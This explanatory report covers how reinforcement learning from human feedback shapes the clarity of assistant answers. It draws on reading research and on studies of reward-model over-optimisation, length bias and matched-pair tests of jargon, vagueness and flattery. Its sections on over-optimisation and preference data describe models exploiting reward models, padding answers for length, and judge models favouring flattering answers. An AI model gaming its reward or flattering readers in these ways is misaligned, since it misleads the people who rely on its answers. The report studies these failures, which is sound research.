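# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the clarity of AI-written text

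## How ratings train a model, and what makes a text easy to understand

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters, usually paid contractors, read two or more answers to the same request and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and developers have used some version of it to train most assistants since then.

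Raters may like an answer that is hard to understand. The rater who judges an answer is often not the reader who has to use it, perhaps to repair a program or decide about a medicine. Understanding the evidence on whether ratings help readers requires some background on how a rating changes a model's wording and what psychologists know about why some sentences are hard.

### From ratings to a trained model

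Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a large amount of raw text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model usually continues a text rather than answering the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble about a gambling law, plant breeders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave his name and dates in office in two sentences. Not all of that improvement comes from ratings. Later evidence shows that ratings can also do harm, but a base model without further training is barely usable.

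Developers first teach the base model to answer prompts by having it imitate good examples. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For this stage, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors.

For the ratings, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to each prompt, which they ranked from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on the better answer in a pair about 73% of the time. The contractors also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about things like invented facts, violent content and failure to follow the instruction. None of the questions covered clarity. The instructions for the final evaluations did list clear language,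 and not rambling, among the signs of a helpful answer, so clarity could affect the ratings, but the data didn't record it separately. The OpenAI team also pointed out that the contractors had not written the prompts and could be wrong about what the user wanted.

The next step turns the choices into a score. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, r. Developers usually connect that number to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

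P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a single score means nothing on its own.

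Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is stronger. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other raters.

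This step assumes that a number can represent what a person wants from an answer and that a neural network can learn that number, as *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper adds that raters supply far too few judgements to cover everything a model might write, so the score can be wrong for answers unlike those in the data. The score also leaves out information about clarity. A clear answer with one small mistake and an unclear answer with none each receive a single number, with no record of the reason for it.

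Finally the language model itself changes. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a penalty, and the model maximises the average of

r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

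The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The larger the constant β, the stronger the penalty and the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further would raise its score. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

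They also write down the exact solution to this problem:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see how strongly the exponential acts, suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, plainly (99% of the time at the start) or with headings and bullet points (1%). Suppose also that the reward model scores the bulleted answer one point higher, which corresponds to raters preferring it about 73% of the time. With β at 1, the bulleted answer rises to about 3%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 60%, and with β at 0.1 it passes 99%. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to use bullets almost every time. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, though a training run of limited length may not reach the optimum.

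Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method often discussed alongside RLHF, uses the same pairs of answers but no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, rearranged the solution above to express the score as β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model can learn directly from the pairs by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the starting point and lowering that of the rejected one. DPO makes the same assumptions about raters as RLHF.

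Training on verifiable rewards is a bigger departure from human feedback because no rater takes part. A program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running tests on code, and rewards the model if the answer passes. The wording of an explanation does not affect the reward unless the check covers it.

Developers combine these methods. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with verifiable rewards on reasoning problems, then trained it to imitate about 800,000 filtered examples, and finished with a round that mixed verifiable rewards with preference scores. By 2026 the leading assistants go through many such rounds, so it is hard to trace a habit of style to any one round, although Lambert considers preference training the stage that is largely about style.

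### Why some sentences are hard

Psychologists who study reading mostly measure how long it takes. In a common set-up, used in *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), participants press the space bar to reveal a sentence one word at a time. They cannot go back, and they answer a simple question about some of the sentences. A long wait before the next press suggests that something at that point took effort.

Unexpected words are one well-documented source of reading effort. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. In bits, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed several collections of reading data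 and found support for a logarithmic relation between a word's probability and the time it takes to read. The review *Prediction in reading* illustrates that, under this relation, doubling a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should shorten reading time as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1. Differences among very unlikely words therefore still matter, and replacing a baffling word with one that is only uncommon helps the reader.

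Surprisal also gives a reason to doubt that fewer words always mean less work for the reader. Because surprisal is a logarithm, the surprisals of the words in a passage add up to the surprisal of the whole passage. A writer who conveys the same message in half the words removes many predictable words and leaves less context for predicting the rest. The reader saves some time, but probably less than half.

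Predictability doesn't fully explain how hard a sentence is to read. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb, then reach "fell" and have to reinterpret the sentence as being about a horse that somebody raced past the barn. According to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026), surprisal underestimates how much trouble readers have with these "garden-path" sentences. The paper's hypothesis is that surprisal combines every expectation the reader has to revise, when the hard part is revising the structure of the sentence.

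A sentence can also be harder to understand when related words are far apart. In "The committee gave the researcher who had spent two years in the archive a prize", ten words separate "gave" from "a prize". The sentence is less clumsy as "The committee gave a prize to the researcher who had spent two years in the archive", which puts them together. *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* describes the Dependency Locality Theory, under which connecting two words takes more effort the farther apart they are. Readers also tend to connect a phrase to whatever is nearest. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* gives the example "Mary said that the kids will swim yesterday", which sounds like nonsense because readers attach "yesterday" to "will swim" instead of "said".

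The usual explanation is working memory, the limited memory people use for what they are currently doing. A reader has to remember the first word of a pair until the second appears, and *The Distribution of Lexical Information Within Dependency Spans* describes longer distances between the two as leaving more unfinished structure to keep in mind.

The evidence that distance between related words makes a text harder to read is less consistent than the evidence for surprisal. In a Persian experiment, *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates*, people read a verb more slowly when it was further from the word it pairs with, whether the verb was easy or hard to predict. This suggests that distance has an effect separate from predictability. But *Modeling Memory Effects in a Head-Final Language With Category Locality* did not find the difficulty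 the theory predicts, and it lists several earlier English and Japanese studies that didn't either. One explanation it offers is that readers may recall the earlier word before they reach the later one. Keeping related words together looks like sound advice for writers, but the evidence is too mixed to treat it as a law.

People also differ in working memory, and if memory is the bottleneck, those with less of it should slow down more as the distance between related words grows. *When High-Capacity Readers Slow Down and Low-Capacity Readers Speed Up* found instead that readers with more working memory slowed down and those with less sped up. Readers who can no longer follow a sentence may stop trying to connect the words and move on. Fast reading would then be a sign of failure, which is a good reason not to treat reading time as a measure of understanding.

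How easy a text is to understand also depends on what the reader already knows, because a word is predictable only to somebody with the right expectations. The overview *Introduction* (2016), on cognitive issues in language processing, traces differences between readers to their working memory and their knowledge of grammar. Knowledge of the subject must have a similar effect. For example, seeing "stale" next to "cache" would surprise most people who aren't programmers.

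### Padding and over-compression

Suppose an online shop was slow all morning, and its manager, who doesn't program, asks an assistant why. Here is an invented answer with too little in it:

> Great question! Slowdowns like this can have many causes, and it is important to consider each of them carefully. In this case, the issue appears to relate to the way the system handles cached data. Caching is a common technique that can improve performance, but it can also create challenges when it is not managed well. Overall, a problem with caching and retries seems to have led to the slowdown you noticed.

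Here is one with too much packed into it:

> Slowdown root cause: stale-cache retry guard failure.

And here is a clear one:

> The shop was slow because the price service flooded the database with requests. The service keeps its own copy of the prices. When that copy is out of date, it requests a new one from the database, and if the request fails it tries again. It should stop after three tries, but the code that counts them has a bug, so the service kept trying.

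The two answers are similar in length, at 72 words for the padded one and 65 for the clear one, but they differ in information density, the amount of meaning per word. Most of the padded answer would be true of nearly any slowdown, and the manager finishes it without learning what broke.

The compressed note has the opposite fault. It contains most of the facts, but the manager has to do the work of decompression, which means recovering the full meaning from the words on the page. This is hard because "stale-cache retry guard failure" strings together four pieces without grammar to connect them, and they can be grouped in pairs in five ways. Even with the right grouping, the relationships between the pieces are unclear. A "retry guard" might guard against retries or be a guard that retries, and the "failure" might be something the guard suffered or something it caused. To save space, the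 writer cut the verbs and prepositions that would have settled these questions. Whether a text is over-compressed depends on the reader. The programmer who wrote the guard might find the note the best of the three answers, since she can fill in every gap from memory.

Real assistants also pad their answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave a paragraph of what "some experts believe" before saying that there was no hard evidence. An appendix to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how a Tülu 3 model answered the same question before and after preference training. The earlier answer has four paragraphs. The later one adds numbered points, bold labels and lists of applications and challenges,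 though Lambert says the information is much the same. His explanation is that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly.

### Four measures of ease

"Easy to understand" can mean several things, and studies of AI-written text measure different ones.

Perceived clarity is how clear a text seems to the person judging it, and researchers measure it by asking that person. Comprehension is what a reader can correctly answer, check or do after reading. The padded answer above would probably do well on perceived clarity because every sentence in it is smooth and familiar. But if the manager were then asked which part of the program needs repair, they could at best reply "something to do with caching". After reading the clear answer, they could name the part that counts the tries.

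A readability score is a number computed from surface features of a text, such as the length of its words and sentences, without testing any readers. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, gives its result as an American school grade. It puts the clear answer at about grade 5.5 and the compressed note at about 5.7, or about 3.8 if the program counts "stale-cache" as two words. By that measure, an eleven-year-old could read either one. The formula counts "guard" as a short word but can't account for the manager not knowing what it refers to.

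Legibility is how easily a less capable reader, human or model, can follow and check an argument. A legible argument can still be wrong, but it is useful because the mistake is easy to find. For example, a child who can multiply 17 by 4 will spot the bad step in "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 398". If the answer is only "17 × 24 = 398", it looks just as clear and scores as well on any readability formula, but the child has to redo the whole calculation to find out that it is wrong.

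## The theoretical argument: what a rating can say about a reader's understanding

A simple argument suggests that ratings should make assistants clearer, even if nobody defines clarity. Confusion is unpleasant, so a rater who gets lost in one answer will tend to prefer another. The reward model learns to give confusing answers low scores, and the language model learns to avoid them.

The argument depends on four conditions:

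1. The rater reads as the reader would, so what confuses one also confuses the other.
2. Perceived clarity tracks comprehension, so people can do more with an answer that seems clearer.
3. The reward model captures clarity instead of predicting raters' choices from other features.
4. Optimisation preserves the link, so answers are still clear once the language model has learned to score highly.

None of these links has to hold perfectly, but small losses compound. In the simplest statistical model, where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between a reader's comprehension and how clear the answer seems to that reader, 0.7 between how clear it seems to the reader and to the rater, and 0.7 between how clear it seems to the rater and the reward. The correlation between reward and comprehension is then only about 0.34, even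 before the language model starts optimising for the reward.

### Raters and readers

Developers need raters who can spot mistakes, so they have good reason to hire experts for subjects like programming and medicine. But an expert can fill in gaps that would stop an ordinary reader, so a programmer rating answers meant for the shop manager might well choose the compressed note.

Raters also have a reason to hurry. In *Why AI writing is mid*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert points out that people who create training data are often paid a fixed amount per item. He suspects that this pushes them to move on instead of rewarding a richer, more complex answer. A rater who spends four minutes working through an explanation earns half as much per hour as one who spends two. Lambert gives no figures for the effect, but the incentive favours answers that look good at a glance.

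Raters also seldom have to use the answer. The manager has to tell somebody what to repair and will soon find out if the explanation didn't help, while the rater goes on to the next pair. Arena, a public website where people ask two unnamed models their own questions and vote for the better answer, comes closer to making the rater and the reader the same person. But even there, people can vote before they try to use the answer.

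### The feeling of having understood

Even a rater who matches the reader perfectly can only report how clear an answer seemed. People treat the ease of taking something in, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as evidence about other things. For example, they are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant such as the typeface.

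Fluency can also mislead people about how much they have learned. Much of the earlier research varied simple things like fonts, but Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues studied teaching. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, they found that a more fluent instructor made students more confident but did not help them learn more. A smooth, padded answer from an assistant could easily have the same effect on a rater.

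People also overestimate how well they can explain things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after having to explain than before.

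The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise report that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. People often ask assistants how something works or why it broke, and a feeling of understanding is least reliable for these questions. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the illusion, since researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

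It is less certain why ratings drop after an explanation. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. So a failed explanation may make people more modest in general, rather than only showing them a gap in their knowledge of the zip they tried to explain. Either way, a rater who never has to explain anything doesn't get this correction.

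These experiments mostly concern what people think they already know. Rating is closer to a task in which people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one and then take a test on each. According to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, the average agreement between judgements and test results is only about 0.25 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually measure this agreement with Goodman–Kruskal gamma. At these values, when a reader feels that she understood one text better than another and her test scores differ, she scored higher on the text she felt she understood better about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

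That figure may not apply exactly to raters. They compare two answers to the same question, often side by side, which could make differences in clarity easier to see than between texts on different subjects.

Raters also notice when they are confused. A non-programmer who can't work out what a "retry guard" is knows that something is wrong and can choose the other answer. Raters get no such warning from text that reads smoothly but teaches them little. Training on ratings should therefore be better at removing undefined terms and tangled sentences than at removing padding, as long as the raters don't know the subject too well.

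Developers could get more accurate judgements by changing the rating task. Readers judge their understanding better if they have to summarise a text from memory after a delay, or if they expect a test that requires them to draw inferences. Both methods take longer than clicking on the better answer.

AI may also make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people can mistake information they could easily look up or get from an AI for their own knowledge, and a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. The claim about AI is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it fits the older results.

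### One score for many qualities

Raters usually give one overall verdict, which mixes clarity with completeness, tone and correctness. Even a reward model that learns their taste exactly can then lead training to remove clarity. Suppose that raters care about only two things and the reward model has learned this rule:

reward = 0.6 × apparent completeness + 0.4 × ease

Answer A is easy to read but looks incomplete, so it scores 1 for completeness and 3 for ease. Answer B looks thorough but is hard to read, so it scores 3 for completeness and 1 for ease. A's reward is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 1.8, and B's is (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 1) = 2.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.4 means raters choose B about 60% of the time.

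If a language model starts out equally likely to write either answer and is trained with β at 0.1, then at the optimum B is exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55, times as likely as A. The easy answer, A, falls from half of all answers to fewer than one in fifty, even though the raters valued ease and the reward model reflected that correctly.

The result changes if the model can also write an answer C that scores 3 on both counts, for a reward of 3. Even if the model starts with a 1% chance of writing C and splits the rest equally between A and B, it ends up writing C about 98% of the time. So ratings reward ease of reading when it doesn't make an answer look less complete, but they work against it when the model has to give up one for the other. That must happen often, because each extra caveat makes an answer look more complete and gives the reader more to get through.

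A single score also hides disagreement among raters. The 60% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards B, or that six in ten firmly want B and the other four firmly want A. The formula gives the same difference in reward in both cases, and the trained model produces B almost every time. If readers are divided as in the second case, four in ten nearly always get the answer that suits them worse. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert makes the related complaint that companies optimise for an average user although users probably disagree about what good writing is.

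Real reward models make mistakes too, and mistakes about clarity can be hard to see in their overall accuracy. If only one comparison in twenty depends on clarity, a reward model that performs at chance on those comparisons loses 2.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with one that gets them all right. Length is much easier for a reward model to detect than clarity, and raters often favour longer text.

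### Style as part of the information

Some of what raters like about a text's presentation helps convey its content. Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and points out that a good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did. A correct explanation in an unusable form is little help to anyone, and raters can tell developers which forms people find pleasant to use.

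Lambert's examples also show that raters don't reward length alone. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models did extremely well on Arena, and he describes them as more succinct and clever than other models of the time. Another model, Starling Beta, climbed ten places on Arena after preference training. Its answers got longer, but he thinks the extra length helped the people rating them. These examples give good reason to think style affects whether people like an answer, but an Arena vote doesn't test what the voter understood.

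Lambert accepts that developers can take this too far. He quotes a note from Alibaba's Qwen team, which found that DPO improved its models' results in human preference evaluations but worsened their benchmark scores.

He is much less happy with the outcome in the Interconnects essay. He says that preference training balances clarity against helpfulness, honesty and other aims, so no single quality stands out, and that good writing is harder to measure than most of them. He adds that training also unintentionally rewards qualities that are easier to detect, such as length and flattery. He doesn't see much money in better prose either. By his account, GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better than its rivals, but OpenAI withdrew it almost immediately because it was slow and uneconomic.

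The two positions are compatible, since ratings can improve presentation a great deal and still miss the parts that are hard to measure. But Lambert mostly uses "good writing" to mean prose with a voice, which he says takes longer to read and would be worse for most of his own uses of AI. The shop manager doesn't need that kind of prose, so Lambert's complaint that AI prose is flat has little bearing on comprehension. His points about competing aims and poor measurement do apply directly to clarity.

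### Over-optimisation

Training a language model to get higher scores from a reward model can make its answers worse, because the training moves it towards answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early attempt to measure the effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model. The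 gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. For this method the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

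Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the learned score equals true quality plus independent error, that both are normally distributed, and that the error has three times the variance of the quality. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly selects for lucky errors, so each extra point of score brings only a quarter of a point of quality on average, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors followed a different distribution or another mechanism was at work. One candidate is a feature that helps in ordinary amounts and hurts in large ones, such as headings, which help a reader find things in a long answer unless there is one above every sentence.

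In these experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It didn't produce a better gold score at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge results and found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

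Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain that grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41% if K is large enough. If K grows much faster than log M, the developer risks over-optimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted closely. It still fitted well when the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels.

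The judge in each of these experiments was a model, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. The experiments measure how far a learned score drifts from the judgments it was trained on, which in RLHF come from human raters. A developer who collects plenty of comparisons and stops training before the score drifts too far may well get answers that raters prefer. But if raters mistake fluency for understanding, more comparisons will only make the reward model reproduce that error more accurately.

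### Rewarding what readers can do

Developers could instead reward an answer for what it lets people do:

reward = share of readers who succeed − c × average reading time in minutes

Success could mean answering questions correctly, finding an error or repairing a program, and c is how much each minute of the reader's time counts against the explanation. If time didn't count, the best explanation of a slow website might be an hour-long course on databases. Measuring only time wouldn't work either, because a reader who gives up also finishes quickly.

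Suppose 90% of readers can name the broken part after a one-minute explanation and 95% can after a five-minute one. The longer explanation adds 5 percentage points but takes four more minutes to read, so it is better only if c, the number of points a minute of reading time is worth, is less than 1.25. A hospital would probably choose a lower c than an online shop.

This target doesn't depend on anyone's impression of clarity, but measuring it takes a lot of work. Somebody has to write a test for each prompt and make sure that readers can't pass it without reading the answer. A rater can compare two answers in one sitting, but the test needs different readers for each answer, because a person who has read one explanation already knows what happened and can't be used to test the other.

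Individual results are also noisy. Suppose that 80% of readers succeed with one answer and 70% with another. With one reader for each, both succeed or both fail 62% of the time, so the result doesn't show which answer is better. In the remaining cases, the better answer wins only about 63% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 290 readers per answer. Training can use noisier labels by averaging over many prompts, but it then needs more labels, and Gao and colleagues found even ordinary preference labels too expensive for their experiments.

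Optimisation can distort this measure too. A model might learn to state the facts that tests usually ask for and leave the rest unexplained, so the tests would have to vary. A weaker model could replace human readers at far lower cost, provided that it gets stuck in the same places as people.

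## Preference data: what raters and reward models favour

Testing readers is slow and expensive, so much of the evidence about ratings comes from the ratings themselves. Researchers look at which answers people chose, which answers reward models score highly, and how often people and models disagree. This can show what training will reward, but it doesn't measure whether readers understood the answers.

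### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI used RLHF to train models to write summaries before it used the method for InstructGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Raters picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and the researchers published almost 65,000 of these comparisons. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to somebody who could read only the summary, so the raters had to imagine what that reader would understand.

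Earlier work had produced summaries that raters liked but researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Raters also scored some summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities: coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coherence meant how easy the summary was to read on its own, so it measured perceived clarity. The models trained on human feedback scored higher on all four than those trained only by imitation, so training on feedback improved perceived clarity as well as content. Coverage improved most. Raters gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from the larger RLHF model, compared with 20% for an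 imitation model of the same size and 23% for summaries written by people.

The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Adjusting for length reduced raters' preference for the RLHF summaries over the human ones by about 5%, but raters still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over the imitation model. Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens, which limited how much length the models could add, but an assistant answering a question usually has much more room.

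### How much of the reward is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of longer answers in *A Long Way to Go*, training Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. The Stack Exchange set ranks pairs of technical answers by readers' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately bad one, so nobody had to choose between them.

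The researchers sorted answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band, so any gain within a band had to come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
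| How often the longer answer wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Win rate over the starting model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the only reward is for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept answers shorter, the share rose to 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which probably explains why length mattered less there.

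The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward depends only on the answer's length. It is 1 at exactly the target length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Models trained with this reward won about as often as those trained with a real reward model. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favour length.

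But the judges' choices depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the length formula produced answers averaging 118 tokens, which beat the starting model's 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by describing things more fully. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

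WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, but the scores of the reward model trained on their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons during training to see why. The reward model never became confident about most of them. It learned mainly from a small number of easy ones, in which raters had usually chosen the longer answer. In most of its confident mistakes, it favoured the longer answer when raters had chosen the shorter one.

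Even without such mistakes, reinforcement learning would amplify the raters' mild preference, as in the earlier example with bullet points. A win rate of 55.7% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23. With β at 0.04, the value in these experiments, the optimal model would multiply the odds of writing the longer of two otherwise equal answers by about 300.

To remove the preference for longer answers from the data, the researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This helped on only one of three datasets, Stack Exchange. The language model's answers there averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. Other fixes,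 such as penalising long answers, sometimes stopped the reward from improving.

None of this proves that longer answers are harder to understand. The clear explanation of the slow shop is about nine times as long as the compressed note, and a rater would be right to prefer it. To find out whether raters like length for its own sake, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in length and as little else as possible.

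### Matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer with more of one feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both versions.

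In one pair about the benefits of exercise, the plain version reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The version with jargon begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". Both make roughly the same point, so comparing them is close to a direct test of a preference for plain wording over jargon.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a large public collection of comparisons. On average, the scores conflicted with the majority verdict 39.4% of the time.

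People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, but the reward models gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time. So when extra words add little, people tend to prefer the shorter answer. This suggests that people who chose longer answers in other datasets were often responding to the content of the extra words.

The difference was similar for jargon, with people choosing the version with jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models 47.5%. The reward models didn't favour jargon, but they failed to learn people's strong dislike of it. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. They did equally badly on vagueness, scoring the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Later experiments likewise found almost no link between reward scores and legibility.

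Reward models matched people's preferences much more closely on lists. The models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference for lists can decide nearly every choice, so these rates don't show that formatting is usually a major consideration for raters.

The researchers also tested three general-purpose models that developers use as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Their choices also often differed from people's on length and vagueness. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore get more padding than the human raters would have favoured.

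To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, although people in the matched pairs mostly rejected jargon. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with other things that raters value, such as detail or expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the technical words instead. Lists also won 65.5% of the time. The data explains the preference for length less well, because the correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in Skywork as in the matched pairs.

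The people judging the matched pairs may also have been more careful than ordinary raters. They had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per feature. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge of research on language processing. They presumably spotted vague answers more easily than most readers would.

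### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them on more examples. They took comparisons from Skywork in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Jargon then appeared only in the losing answer, which taught the reward model not to favour jargon. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

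This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length (95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11). It rose slightly for lists and flattery, although those changes could also be due to chance.

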